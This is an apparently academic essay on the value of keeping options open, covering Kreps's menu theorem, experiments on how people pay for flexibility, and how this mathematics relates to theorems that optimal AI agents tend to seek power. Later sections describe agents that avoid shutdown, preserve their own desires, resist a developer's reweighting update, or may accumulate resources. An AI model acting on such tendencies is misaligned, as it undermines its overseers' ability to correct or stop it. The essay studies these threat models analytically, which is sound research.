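On the unanimity rule, the diner ranks steak and chicken together above steak alone, since the longer menu contains the shorter one. This favors keeping options open when doing so has no drawback. Now suppose the steak restaurant is next door, the one with both dishes is a drive away, and the drive lowers each score by 0.05. At the distant restaurant, steak scores 0.95 for enjoyment and −0.05 for health, while chicken scores −0.05 for enjoyment and 0.95 for health. She does best next door for enjoyment and at the distant restaurant for health. The two values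 give opposite rankings, so she has no overall ranking of the restaurants. The same is true for any drive that lowers each score by less than 1.

A shorter drive doesn't help. Steak is already the best dish for enjoyment, so any drive is a pure loss by that standard. Unanimity therefore requires an agent to give something up for an option only if all of her values gain. Here it ranks neither driving nor staying above the other, so she may do either.

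She might narrow the disagreement by considering only weights on enjoyment between 0.4 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.4, adding chicken to steak raises the menu's value from 0.4 to 0.6, so the drive is worth making if it takes away less than 0.2. With a weight of 0.6, it is never worth making. The rule still gives no answer when the drive takes away less than 0.2, and it now rules out the drive when it takes away more. The drive would be worth making under every weight only if chicken were better than steak under every weight, and then a restaurant that served only chicken would do.

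Her choice will therefore depend on something other than her values, such as a habit of staying put unless all her values favor a change, or of keeping options open when in doubt. An AI system built to act only when all its values agree would need some such default, and whoever designed the default would have decided how hard the system works for options. If we saw the system give something up for more options, we could not conclude that having several values led it to do so.

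### Turning down free information

Good's theorem doesn't cover an agent that uses the worst-score rule, which may prefer not to know something even when knowing is free.

Suppose the restaurant serves only a small mixed plate, which scores 0.4 on both enjoyment and health, and a "chef's choice", for which the chef tosses a fair coin and serves steak on heads and chicken on tails. The chef's choice has an expected score of 0.5 on each value. A diner who judges each item by the worse of its two expected scores will order the chef's choice, which is worth 0.5 to her.

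Now suppose the waiter offers to reveal the result of the toss before she orders. If it was heads, the chef's choice is steak, which scores 1 and 0, so its worse score is 0. If it was tails, the chef's choice is chicken, and its worse score is also 0. Either way she will order the small plate and get 0.4. If she plans step by step on Monday, expecting to follow her rule again at each stage, she can foresee this and would give up as much as 0.1 not to hear the result. She would also give up as much as 0.1 to have the small plate removed from the menu, because she could then hear the result and still eat what the chef brings. So she has a preference for commitment, although her values don't change and nothing tempts her.

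The same thing can happen to an agent with one value and several sets of probabilities. Suppose a diner knows that exactly one of two dishes, the fish and the lamb, is good tonight. She has no idea which, so she considers every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 that it is the fish. A good dish is worth 1 to her, a bad one nothing, and bread and cheese are worth 0.4. If a fair coin decides which dish she gets, her probability of a good one is 0.5, whatever the probability for the fish. But once she hears that the coin landed on the fish, the lowest probability she considers for a good dish is 0.1, so she orders the bread and cheese. She does the same if she hears that it landed on the lamb. As long as she plans step by step and prepares for the worst case, she is better off not hearing the result of the coin toss.

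One reply is that she should plan ahead and keep to the plan. On Monday, the diner with two values can list everything she might do once she hears the result of the toss:

| Plan | Expected enjoyment | Expected health | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef's choice whatever the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Small plate whatever the result | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chef's choice on heads, small plate on tails | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
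| Small plate on heads, chef's choice on tails | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The best plan is to order the chef's choice regardless of what she hears, and it is worth 0.5, the same as if she had heard nothing. In general, an agent that chooses among whole plans never loses by receiving free information, because it can ignore the information and do what it would have done without it.

It is harder to say whether she should keep to the plan. The chef's choice is better than the small plate for both her values, 0.5 against 0.4, so planning step by step leaves her worse off on both. But after she hears "steak", the plan requires her to order a dinner that does nothing for her health, although her own rule ranks the small plate higher. The coin gave her health a fair chance on Monday, and by Friday that chance is gone. This may seem minor at dinner, but if the woman with the job offer had tossed a coin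 and it had come up "go abroad", she might well think that her father's need was still a reason to reconsider.

A diner who uses the unanimity rule has less trouble. Once she hears "steak", she can't rank the steak against the small plate, since one is better for enjoyment and the other for health. She can keep to her plan without acting against any ranking she has, but she is equally free to abandon it. That freedom could hurt her in a series of trades. Suppose she swaps a good steak for chicken, which she can't rank against the steak, and then swaps the chicken for a slightly worse steak. She now has a dish that is worse for enjoyment than the one she started with and no better for health. To avoid this, she only has to remember what she gave up and refuse anything worse, which requires no extra options. Kraus and Sagi find that their agents are immune to manipulation only if they put a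 premium on flexibility, but those agents expect to have a complete ranking later.

### Can an AI settle a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognize hard choices because their designers build them to optimize. The most common method is to give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score and picks the path that scores best. The equal-weights diner chooses the same way, so having many objectives gives the car no reason to have any path available besides the best one.

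The main alternative, Pareto optimization, discards every option that another option beats on all objectives. Wang cites researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, identified the rules that no other rule beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. For the diner, this method would keep all three dishes. It would also keep them if she were indifferent or clearly preferred one, so having many options left doesn't show that the choice is hard.

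Wang proposes a possible remedy, an AI with several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently and that has a preference only when they all agree. Suppose one model gives enjoyment a weight of 0.45 and the other 0.55. The first scores steak 0.45 and chicken 0.55, and the second does the reverse. They still rank the two in opposite orders if a better cut raises the steak's enjoyment from 1 to 1.1, as the small-improvement test requires. But both models give the mixed plate 0.6, above the chicken and the original steak, so the system would face no hard choice among those three. Wang presents this as a concept and does not test whether it would work in practice.

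Large language models are a less clear case. Wang regards them as playing the role of a decision-maker without weighing objectives of their own, and adds that no study of their behavior has distinguished incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Behavior alone may never be enough to make that distinction. A person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may already have preferred Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case.

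Recognizing a hard choice still leaves the problem of resolving it. Wang describes three things an AI might do:

- It might hand the choice to a person. The person may be able to resolve it, so the AI has a reason to keep both options available for them.
- It might pick at random. It could then toss the coin on Monday and book the restaurant that serves the winning dish, so it has no reason to keep both options until Friday.
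- It might revise its own objectives until it has a preference. If it expects to do this and approves of the result in advance, a longer menu may be worth having, as it was for the diner who expected to settle on a weight.

Wang doubts that any known technology lets an AI revise its objectives as people do. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes. Wang adds that building an AI that could do more might be dangerous, since it might change its objectives to something we don't want. Wang also says that some trade-offs between values should perhaps always be left to humans.

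The value of options doesn't depend on whether the AI settles the conflict by itself, though the worry about danger is reasonable. Suppose an AI has two goals and expects its developers to send an update on Friday that sets how much weight each one gets. If it accepts their authority to do so, it has the same reason to keep both steak and chicken available as a person who plans to think the choice over. If it doesn't want the update, it is like the system that expects retraining, and it may prefer to order the mixed plate today.

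## Do people value options as the theory predicts?

Kreps offered his theorem as a description of choice, and researchers have since studied how people choose between real menus, usually for small sums. They can check three predictions separately. Kreps's theory implies that people never rank a menu below one of its subsets. The option-value formula implies that people will give up more for an extra option the more likely they are to change their minds and want it. And if uncertainty and temptation can affect the same agent, as Dekel and colleagues allow, one person should sometimes pay to lengthen a menu and sometimes to shorten one.

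### Paying for two targets instead of one

The closest test of the whole theory is an online experiment by Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*. They hired 239 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A "Low" contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, and a "High" contract paid 40 cents for 50. A "Flex" contract offered both targets, so workers could decide how far to go after they started.

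Each worker did one session under each contract, then made a series of choices between pairs of contracts. In each pair, one contract came with a small bonus, so the choices showed how many cents workers would give up to get the contract they preferred. The computer picked one of these choices at random, and the worker did a last session under the contract they had chosen.

Almost half of the workers gave careless answers, such as turning down a 50-cent bonus that was more than any contract could pay. Dean and McNeill dropped them and kept 124, who divided as follows, next to the shares expected if people had answered at random. They calculated the random shares both by drawing whole rankings at random and by drawing each answer at random.

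| What the worker's choices showed | Share | Random rankings | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for Flex over both other contracts | 35% | 17% | 6% |
| Valued Flex the same as the better single contract | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| No strict preference | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Paid for a shorter menu | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Inconsistent | 9% | not applicable | 59% |

When Dean and McNeill also offered versions with an easier low target, 48 percent of the workers paid for flexibility in at least one version. Excluding careless workers doesn't explain this, since including them raised the share who paid for flexibility in the original version to 43 percent.

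Workers who paid to add a target to their contract were more likely to have chosen that target in their Flex session. Of those who paid to add the low target to the High contract, 37 percent had stopped at 20 sums, compared with 9 percent of the others. Of those who paid to add the high target, 77 percent had done 50 sums, compared with 42 percent of the others. Ahn and Sarver's theory requires both links, which would not have held if workers had paid for options they never used.

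This match has a weakness. Each worker had only one Flex session, so Dean and McNeill had to compare groups of workers and couldn't see whether any one worker's taste varied. That session also came before the questions about contracts. A worker who had just stopped at 20 sums may have paid for the low target because he meant to do the same again, which is foresight about a stable taste. A stable taste doesn't explain why he would also pay for the high target, though.

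Workers who had been too slow to finish 50 sums in a session wanted flexibility less often than the rest (17 percent against 39 percent). This counts against another possible explanation, that workers wanted the low target in case they ran out of time.

### Menus that people value less than their best item

Only 6 percent of Dean and McNeill's workers wanted a shorter menu, which supports monotonicity. Other experiments give the opposite result. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) elicited the value people put on menus of different sizes and contents. People valued a menu significantly less than its preferred item by itself. Alice would value the two equally, and Kreps's diner would value the menu at least as much. Adding an inferior option also lowered a menu's value, although in theory an option nobody would pick makes no difference.

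An earlier version of the study, *On attitude towards choice*, measured value by the payment people would accept for a menu. Separate prices contain errors, so if a researcher takes the highest-priced item to be the preferred one, its price will tend to be too high. That could make the menu look worse than its best item, but it wouldn't explain why an inferior option lowers the value of a menu.

The preference for fewer options also appears outside the usual student samples of laboratory studies. In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde asked a large sample of Germans to choose between one preselected lottery and a set of two others, from which they would then pick. Participants tended to choose the preselected lottery.

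People may dislike even options they can ignore, because choosing takes effort and the effort may grow with the menu. *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences* reports that people choose familiar items more often from large sets than from small ones. Its authors expected this because harder decisions make easy items more attractive. So adding items to a menu may change which of the original items people choose. Kreps's formula leaves out this effect, because it gives a dish the same utility in a given mood on every menu.

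Regret is a more interesting explanation when it comes to the argument about AI, because it starts from the same uncertainty that is supposed to make people want options. Buturak and Evren (2017) describe several researchers' suggestion that someone without a settled ranking may regret her choice when she later learns more about her tastes, and that the risk of regret may grow with the number of options. The diner who wanted a shorter menu was in this position, because she expected to find out only after dinner what she should have ordered.

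The broader literature on "choice overload" is inconclusive. Ong's *Choice averse behavior and sampling risk* reports that reviews pooling these experiments find about as much evidence of people loving choice as of people avoiding it. Ong adds that many shoppers may buy an unfamiliar product to find out whether they like it. If so, what they buy from a large display is a poor guide to what they expect to like.

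The prediction that a longer menu is never worse holds for most people in one carefully designed setting, with two useful targets they had already tried. It fails on average in at least one other setting. We can't use the theory to predict whether it will hold in a given setting, because the theory has no term for the effort of choosing or for regret.

### Does the price follow the chance of a change of mind?

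In the formula, an extra dish is worth the probability of wanting it times the gain when it is wanted. A direct test would measure the probability, the gain and the price for the same person, and none of the experiments here did that.

Dean and McNeill came closest in a second experiment with 149 workers, of whom 61 passed the attention checks. The high target was 30 sums in an easy version and 70 in a hard one. In a third version, the computer chose between 30 and 70 with equal odds after the worker had picked a contract but before the work began. Some workers would rather do 30 sums for 40 cents than 20 for 20 cents, but would choose the 20 sums over doing 70 for 40 cents. These workers need only the High contract in the easy version and only the Low contract in the hard one. They have a reason to prefer Flex to both only in the third version, where they must pick a contract before they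 know the target. The share who paid for flexibility was 41 percent in that version, compared with 23 percent in the easy version and 16 percent in the hard one.

This is the best evidence that uncertainty causes the demand for options, because the researchers added the uncertainty themselves. But the added uncertainty was about how much work the target would take, not about the workers' own tastes. The theory treats the two alike, so the result supports the formula more than it supports the idea that people doubt their own preferences. It also shows that more people paid, but not how the amount varied with the odds. Workers did pay more to add the low target when it was easier, an average of 5.4 cents when it took five sums and 3.9 cents when it took 20. But an easier target is both more likely to be used and more valuable when used, so we can't separate the two effects.

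In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Shin and Ariely found that people's demand for options hardly responds to the options' value. They had 157 people play a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room, and in all three rooms a mouse click paid about 3 cents on average. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one. For half of the players, a door vanished for good if they left it alone for 15 clicks.

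Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times on average, against 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed put, and gave up 14 percent of what they could have earned instead of 8 percent. Some of the switching was a way to learn what the rooms paid, since nobody had told them. In a second experiment with 105 people, some players practised first or learned that the averages were equal. They moved less overall, but the vanishing doors had the same effect on them. With 86 others, Shin and Ariely charged some an extra 3 cents for each move. Vanishing doors still more than doubled the number of moves, from 5.4 to 13.3, averaged over players who did and didn't face the extra charge.

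The fourth experiment, with 91 people, tried to separate a wish for flexibility from a dislike of losing things. Some players could bring back a vanished door for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When bringing it back is free, a vanished door doesn't limit later choices, so a player who wants only flexibility should behave as if the doors were permanent.

| Condition | Average number of moves |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.1 |
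| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Vanished doors return free | 10.4 |
| Vanished doors return for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| Vanished doors return for 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players with free return moved significantly more than those with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that seeing an option disappear is unpleasant in itself. There were only about 18 players per condition, so a real but modest effect of free return could easily have gone unnoticed, and some players may not have understood that they could recover a vanished door. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) treats the game as a version of the explore/exploit dilemma, in which players choose between learning about other rooms and using the best room found so far. The best policy is hard to work out, and a rule such as "never let a door close" avoids that work. But none of this suggests that the earnings players give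 up to keep a door open reflect the probability of using it times the gain from doing so.

Psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, found something closer to the formula, though they interpreted it differently. They asked 24 undergraduates to gamble on slot machines that paid out colored tokens. In each round, a student first picked a room with two machines. In some rooms the machines gave the same mix of colors, and in others they gave different mixes. The values of the colors changed every few rounds, always after the student had committed to a room. This simulated how a person's desires change, as when someone who wanted food becomes thirsty.

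When the two rooms paid the same on average, students chose the room with different machines significantly more than half the time. In some rounds the room with matching machines averaged $2.30 a play and the room with different machines $1.95, and students still chose the two rooms about equally often. The researchers concluded that students gave up money for control and that control may be valuable in itself.

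However, the $1.95 is the average of a machine worth $2.30 and one worth $1.60. A student who always played the better machine would earn $2.30 in the mixed room too, even if the values then changed to favor the other machine. So someone who valued options only for their use would never do worse in the mixed room. In a second experiment, also with 24 students, a computer sometimes alternated between the machines on the student's behalf. The mixed room then lost its appeal, as expected if its value came from being able to pick the better machine. The money was imaginary in both experiments, so nobody gave up anything real for control.

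### Paying to wait

People torn between two options can also pay to postpone the choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked subjects to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone a choice to a later session at a small cost. Subjects postponed often enough that Danan and Ziegelmeyer judged people's preferences to be "significantly incomplete".

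Danan's *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005) explains why such a design is needed. If a person can rank every pair of items, her choice from a pair shows that she likes that item at least as well as the other. If she can't rank the pair, she still has to take something, so her choice reveals no preference. A small fee also rules out indifference, since a person who didn't mind which item she got would take either one rather than pay.

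A subject who pays the fee to postpone her choice may simply be unsure of her future tastes, like Kreps's diner. Suppose she expects to value a lottery at either 7 or 9 next week, with equal odds, and the sure amount is 8. If she chooses now, she gets 8 on average either way. If she waits, she can take the sure 8 in the first case and the lottery in the second, for an average of 8.5, so she should pay up to 0.5 to wait. She has a complete ranking of menus and expects to learn something. If 7 and 9 were instead her valuations by two standards that will still disagree next week, her preferences would be incomplete, but she would have no reason to pay. So Danan and Ziegelmeyer's test detects people who expect their doubt to end. This is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than their title suggests, and the test could miss people whose doubt is permanent.

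Later work has tried to detect incomplete preferences without relying on a wish to wait. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, lets subjects select several items from a menu so that they can show indifference. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment in which people defer choices over lotteries, to measure the range of offers about which they are unsure. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and count any other choices as a failure to rank the options. They find that choices which violate expected utility often fall outside even these flexible models. This evidence better supports treating the woman with the job offer as a realistic case, but it doesn't show whether people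 like her pay for longer menus.

### Flexibility and commitment in one person

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people like Gul and Pesendorfer's vegetarian, who want a temptation removed even though they would resist it. Her subjects did a tedious attention task for pay, and the temptation was to give up some of that pay to read a sensational true story written by another person in the room. Before the task, each subject ranked having no access to the story, having a free choice, and getting the story for certain. A random draw then decided which of these they got, so she could observe people who had asked for no access but received the choice.

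Between 23 and 36 percent of subjects, depending on how strictly Toussaert counted, ranked no access to the story first, the choice of whether to read it second and the story itself last. Only 2.5 percent fitted the usual model of people who expect to give in. Someone who thinks she might give in could also choose the first ranking, so Toussaert asked subjects what they expected to do. Virtually all of those who chose it expected to resist. All but one of those who then faced the choice resisted, compared with fewer than 80 percent of the other subjects. Overall, subjects with the choice did worse at the task, which suggests that resisting took effort, though the story could also have distracted people who weren't tempted to read it.

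People will also pay for commitment. In *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory*, a substantial share of subjects paid to remove a tempting option, and fewer did so when removing it cost more.

Together with Dean and McNeill's 35 percent who paid for a longer menu, these results show that both motives are common, but not that the same people have both. Neither experiment could have shown that, because each sorted people by how they ranked two single items and the pair. A person can't rank the pair above both items and also below one of them, so if she has both motives, only the stronger one appears. Dean and McNeill suggest that this may be why so few people ask for commitment, though they note that a field experiment with data-entry workers in India did find demand for it in a task much like theirs. Researchers need at least three options, like the diner's steak, chicken and fried platter,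 to see both motives in one person.

Arlegi and colleagues came closer in their 2022 experiment by giving the same subjects different kinds of menu. They found that the same person could prefer flexibility with one menu and be averse to choice with another, depending on how she ranked the items. They had expected this to depend on whether she could compare the items and on when she would become able to. The aversion they studied comes from hard comparisons, not temptation, so it is still untested whether a person who pays to keep a useful option also pays to remove a tempting one in the same sitting.

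### Applying the results to other agents

Shin and Ariely cite a 1975 study by Catania that found that pigeons also like having options. Pigeons presumably have no view about their future tastes, and could have acquired the preference because options were usually useful to their ancestors or in their training. An AI system might acquire such a preference in a similar way. The players who kept clicking on doors they had no use for would have seemed to an observer very unsure of their tastes.

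The reasons people give for wanting fewer options transfer no better to AI. Regret and temptation are human traits, and a program that can compare a thousand items with very little computation need not avoid a long menu, though it might if its designers penalize it for computing time.

The arithmetic behind the Flex contract when the target was uncertain does transfer to AI, and it needed no experiment. The experiments add that many people act this way when a few cents are at stake. They don't measure how much anyone would take from others to get an option, because every subject who bought one gave up their own money or effort.

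## How does the theorem relate to power-seeking results about AI?

Kreps's formula adds up the value of the best item on a menu under each possible taste. The best-known theorems about power-seeking AI use a sum of the same form, but to predict how an AI system will probably behave if we don't know its goals.

### POWER in a Markov decision process

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent is always in one of a set of states. Its current state and action determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent receives every time it is in that state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by gᵗ, where g, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule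 for choosing an action in every state, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s onwards.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat V*(s) as the agent's ability to achieve the goal R from state s. To measure its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, they average over a probability distribution of reward functions:

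POWER(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front, (1 − g)/g, turns a total into an amount per step. If the best policy earns r at every later step, V*(s) − R(s) is gr + g²r + g³r and so on, which adds up to gr/(1 − g). Multiplying by the factor gives r.

Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has POWER 1/2, the average of a single reward. If the agent can settle either where it is or in a neighboring state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that can stay where it is but must return after each visit to a neighboring state. Its POWER is (2/3 + g/2)/(1 + g), where g is the discount factor. This falls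 from 2/3 towards 7/12 as later rewards count for more, because the agent can collect the neighboring state's reward only every other step.

### The same formula as Kreps's

A policy determines how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. If we leave out the initial visit to the starting state and multiply the remaining discounted visits by (1 − g)/g, they add up to 1, so they form a lottery over states. The policy's value, on the scale that POWER uses, is the expected reward of that lottery.

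This lets us translate POWER into the language of menus. The menu is the set of lotteries that the agent can reach from state s, and each reward function is a taste. With finitely many reward functions, let p(R) be the probability of R, and let U(x, R) be p(R) times the expected reward of lottery x under R. Then

POWER(s) is the sum, over all reward functions R, of the largest U(x, R) among the lotteries x that the agent can reach from s.

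This is the formula in Kreps's theorem, with an integral replacing the sum if the distribution of reward functions is continuous. Each taste also ranks lotteries by expected utility, like the tastes Dekel and colleagues used to make the theory more precise.

POWER therefore has the properties that Kreps identified. Removing a possible future never raises POWER, and a future that is not strictly best under any reward function adds nothing to it. Turner and colleagues call such futures dominated. For example, an agent that can settle in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them.

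As with Kreps's formula, the ranking depends on both how likely each possible goal is and how much is at stake under it. Changing the distribution over goals can even reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that shutdown has the most POWER if the agent is certain to earn reward only there, just as a steak restaurant is all a diner needs if she is certain to want steak.

Krishna and Sadowski, working in economics, arrived at similar mathematics. They extended Kreps's theory to problems in which each choice affects which choices come later, and their formulas are Bellman equations, which researchers also use to solve Markov decision processes. In their models the agent's tastes may change from one period to the next, whereas the reward function in Turner and colleagues' theorems stays fixed.

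### Who is uncertain?

Turner and colleagues' distribution represents "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". The agent itself knows its reward function from the start and chooses accordingly, whereas Kreps's agent chooses a menu before it knows its own taste. The same average can therefore describe either our uncertainty about an agent's preferences or the agent's own uncertainty about them.

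Suppose an agent stands in a hall with three doors. One leads to shutdown, which has a single outcome, one to a left room with a choice of two outcomes, and one to a right room with a choice of three. The agent can't return to the hall, and the value of each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others.

| Door | Chance that the best of the six outcomes is behind it | Average value of the best outcome behind it |
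|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Left room | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right room | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Agents that know their goals go wherever their favorite outcome is, so half of them go right, a third go left and a sixth shut themselves down. An agent that learns its goal only after it has gone through a door always goes right. It would give up as much as 1/12 to go right rather than left, and as much as 1/4 to go right rather than shut down. An agent that never learns its goal doesn't care which door it takes, since every outcome is worth 1/2 to it on average.

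An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal needs the middle column. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses probabilities of this kind, namely the chance that the best option in one set is at least as good as the best in another. An agent that doesn't yet know its own goal needs the last column, which is POWER. The two columns lead to different predictions once the right door carries a penalty.

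| Price of going right | Agents that know their goals | Agent that learns its goal after entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% go right | Goes right |
| 0.05 | 42% go right | Goes right |
| 0.10 | 34% go right | Goes left |

Uncertainty about its own goal makes the agent's behavior easier to predict, but it doesn't always make the agent seek more options. At a price of 0.10, a third of the agents that know their goals still pay to go right, and the uncertain agent doesn't. Half of the agents that know their goals have their favorite outcome in the right room, and they would give up 0.21 on average to stop someone from locking it, compared with 1/12, or about 0.08, for the uncertain agent. But each of them wants only its own favorite and would be just as happy if the other two outcomes disappeared.

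The two columns can even favor different doors. Suppose one door leads to an outcome worth 0.5 under every goal, and another leads to an outcome worth 10 under one goal in ten and nothing under the rest. Nine in ten agents that know their goals take the first door. An agent that is unsure of its goal takes the second, which is worth 1 on average. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

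The observer's probabilities match the agent's if the agent correctly predicts its own later choices. Ahn and Sarver characterized this case with their conditions on bookings and orders. The power-seeking theorems don't require correct prediction, because the agents in them have nothing to predict about their own tastes.

### Most reward functions

In their main theorems, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They don't assume that rewards are independent or uniform. If the six outcomes have six different rewards, there are 720 ways to assign them. The highest reward falls in the right room in 360 of these, in the left room in 240 and on shutdown in 120. These are the same fractions as before, but they don't depend on how large the rewards are.

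One of their general results concerns two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the futures open after one action include a relabeled copy of the futures open after the other, then the action with more futures is better under at least as many of the reassignments as the other action. The proof pairs each reward function with the one made by swapping the rewards of the matching states. Whenever the smaller region is better under a reward function, the larger region is better under its partner. The larger region is therefore better under at least as many reward functions as the smaller one, and under more of them if it has useful futures beyond the copy.

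A similar result holds for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. That average depends on where the agent ends up, and shutdown is only one of the places it could stay. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most reward functions, the best policy avoids shutdown if the agent can reach other places to stay. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other patterns of play. Most reward functions would therefore make it best to survive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

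These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. They give every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

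### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney wanted results that depend less on the form of the agent's goals or on its environment. He describes a position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes the agent could bring about from it. He draws the agent's utility function at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, and gives none to complete indifference. He compares four ways one position might be more powerful than another.

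| Relation | Condition for more power | Chance that the agent chooses the more powerful position |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the other does, and more | More than 1/2 |
| Interiority | It extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | At least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | More than 1/2 |

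An agent that survives or gets free information has, at least roughly, all the options it would have had otherwise. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could more or less match by doing nothing, and an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Permuted inclusion has the weakest effect. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up.

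An agent that learned its utilities only after choosing would always go down. With independent uniform utilities, going up is worth 1/2 and going down is worth 19/36, so the agent would give up as much as 1/36 to go down. More generally, if the agent's probabilities treat all outcomes alike, relabeling a menu doesn't change the average value of its best option, and adding a lottery that is best under some possible utilities raises that average. An agent with this kind of uncertainty therefore prefers the more powerful position under all four relations.

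Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what his random agents will tend to choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with six possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving the other five equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/8, leaving each of the others at 1/8. An agent that likes every outcome but one, which Tarsney calls easy to please, is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position and has a 7/8 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome, which he calls hard to please, has a 1/5 chance in the first and a 3/8 chance in the second. Either type could be more common under a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, so which position most agents prefer depends on the distribution.

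This proof also limits what we can infer from an agent's uncertainty about itself. An agent that knows it is easy to please, but not which outcome it will dislike, would give up as much as 1/8 to have the veto instead of the boost. An agent that knows it is hard to please, but not which outcome it will like, would give up as much as 7/40 to have the boost instead of the veto. Neither knows which outcome will be the exception, yet they seek different kinds of power. Each has a complete ranking of positions, as Kreps's theorem requires, but an observer who knows only that the agents are uncertain can't work out their rankings.

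Every such ranking puts absolute power at the top. Tarsney defines this as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which amounts to having a menu that includes everything. In the example with the three doors, it is worth 6/7, the average value of the best of six outcomes. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence would be most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a good chance of dominating everyone else. It would be less useful for predicting the behavior of systems in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

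### Three biases of an agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, who has random desires and knows what they are. Her desires can be about her own actions as well as their results, so she might prefer a future she chose to an otherwise identical one she didn't choose. For any two acts in a one-off decision, she is then as likely to prefer one as the other. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

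Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the value she places on each possible world is drawn from the same bell curve. An act that is sure to lead to one world can be very good or very bad for her, while an act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds averages their values and is usually middling. So when she has three or more acts to choose from, one that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow doesn't think this favors gaining technology or intelligence, because their results are hard to predict.

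She is also biased towards preserving her desires. In Gallow's example, she will later choose between a and b. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever she now prefers. If she changes them, she will certainly choose a, but this counts as a third outcome because her desires will have changed. If the values of the three outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, she has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep her desires.

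Finally, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and on each day she can take that day's prize or wait, except that she must take the last one. If the values of the prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, she will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow derives the bias in two ways, depending on how she plans:

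- If she is resolute, she picks a whole plan at the start and keeps to it. Four of the five plans begin with waiting.
- If she is sophisticated, she predicts what she will choose later. She compares the first prize with the best of the other four, which is probably better.

Gallow warns that the bias may not be equally strong in the two cases. If Sia didn't know what the prizes were worth until the second day, she would wait every time. If the values were uniformly distributed, waiting would be worth 4/5 to her and the first prize 1/2, so she would give up as much as 0.3 to wait.

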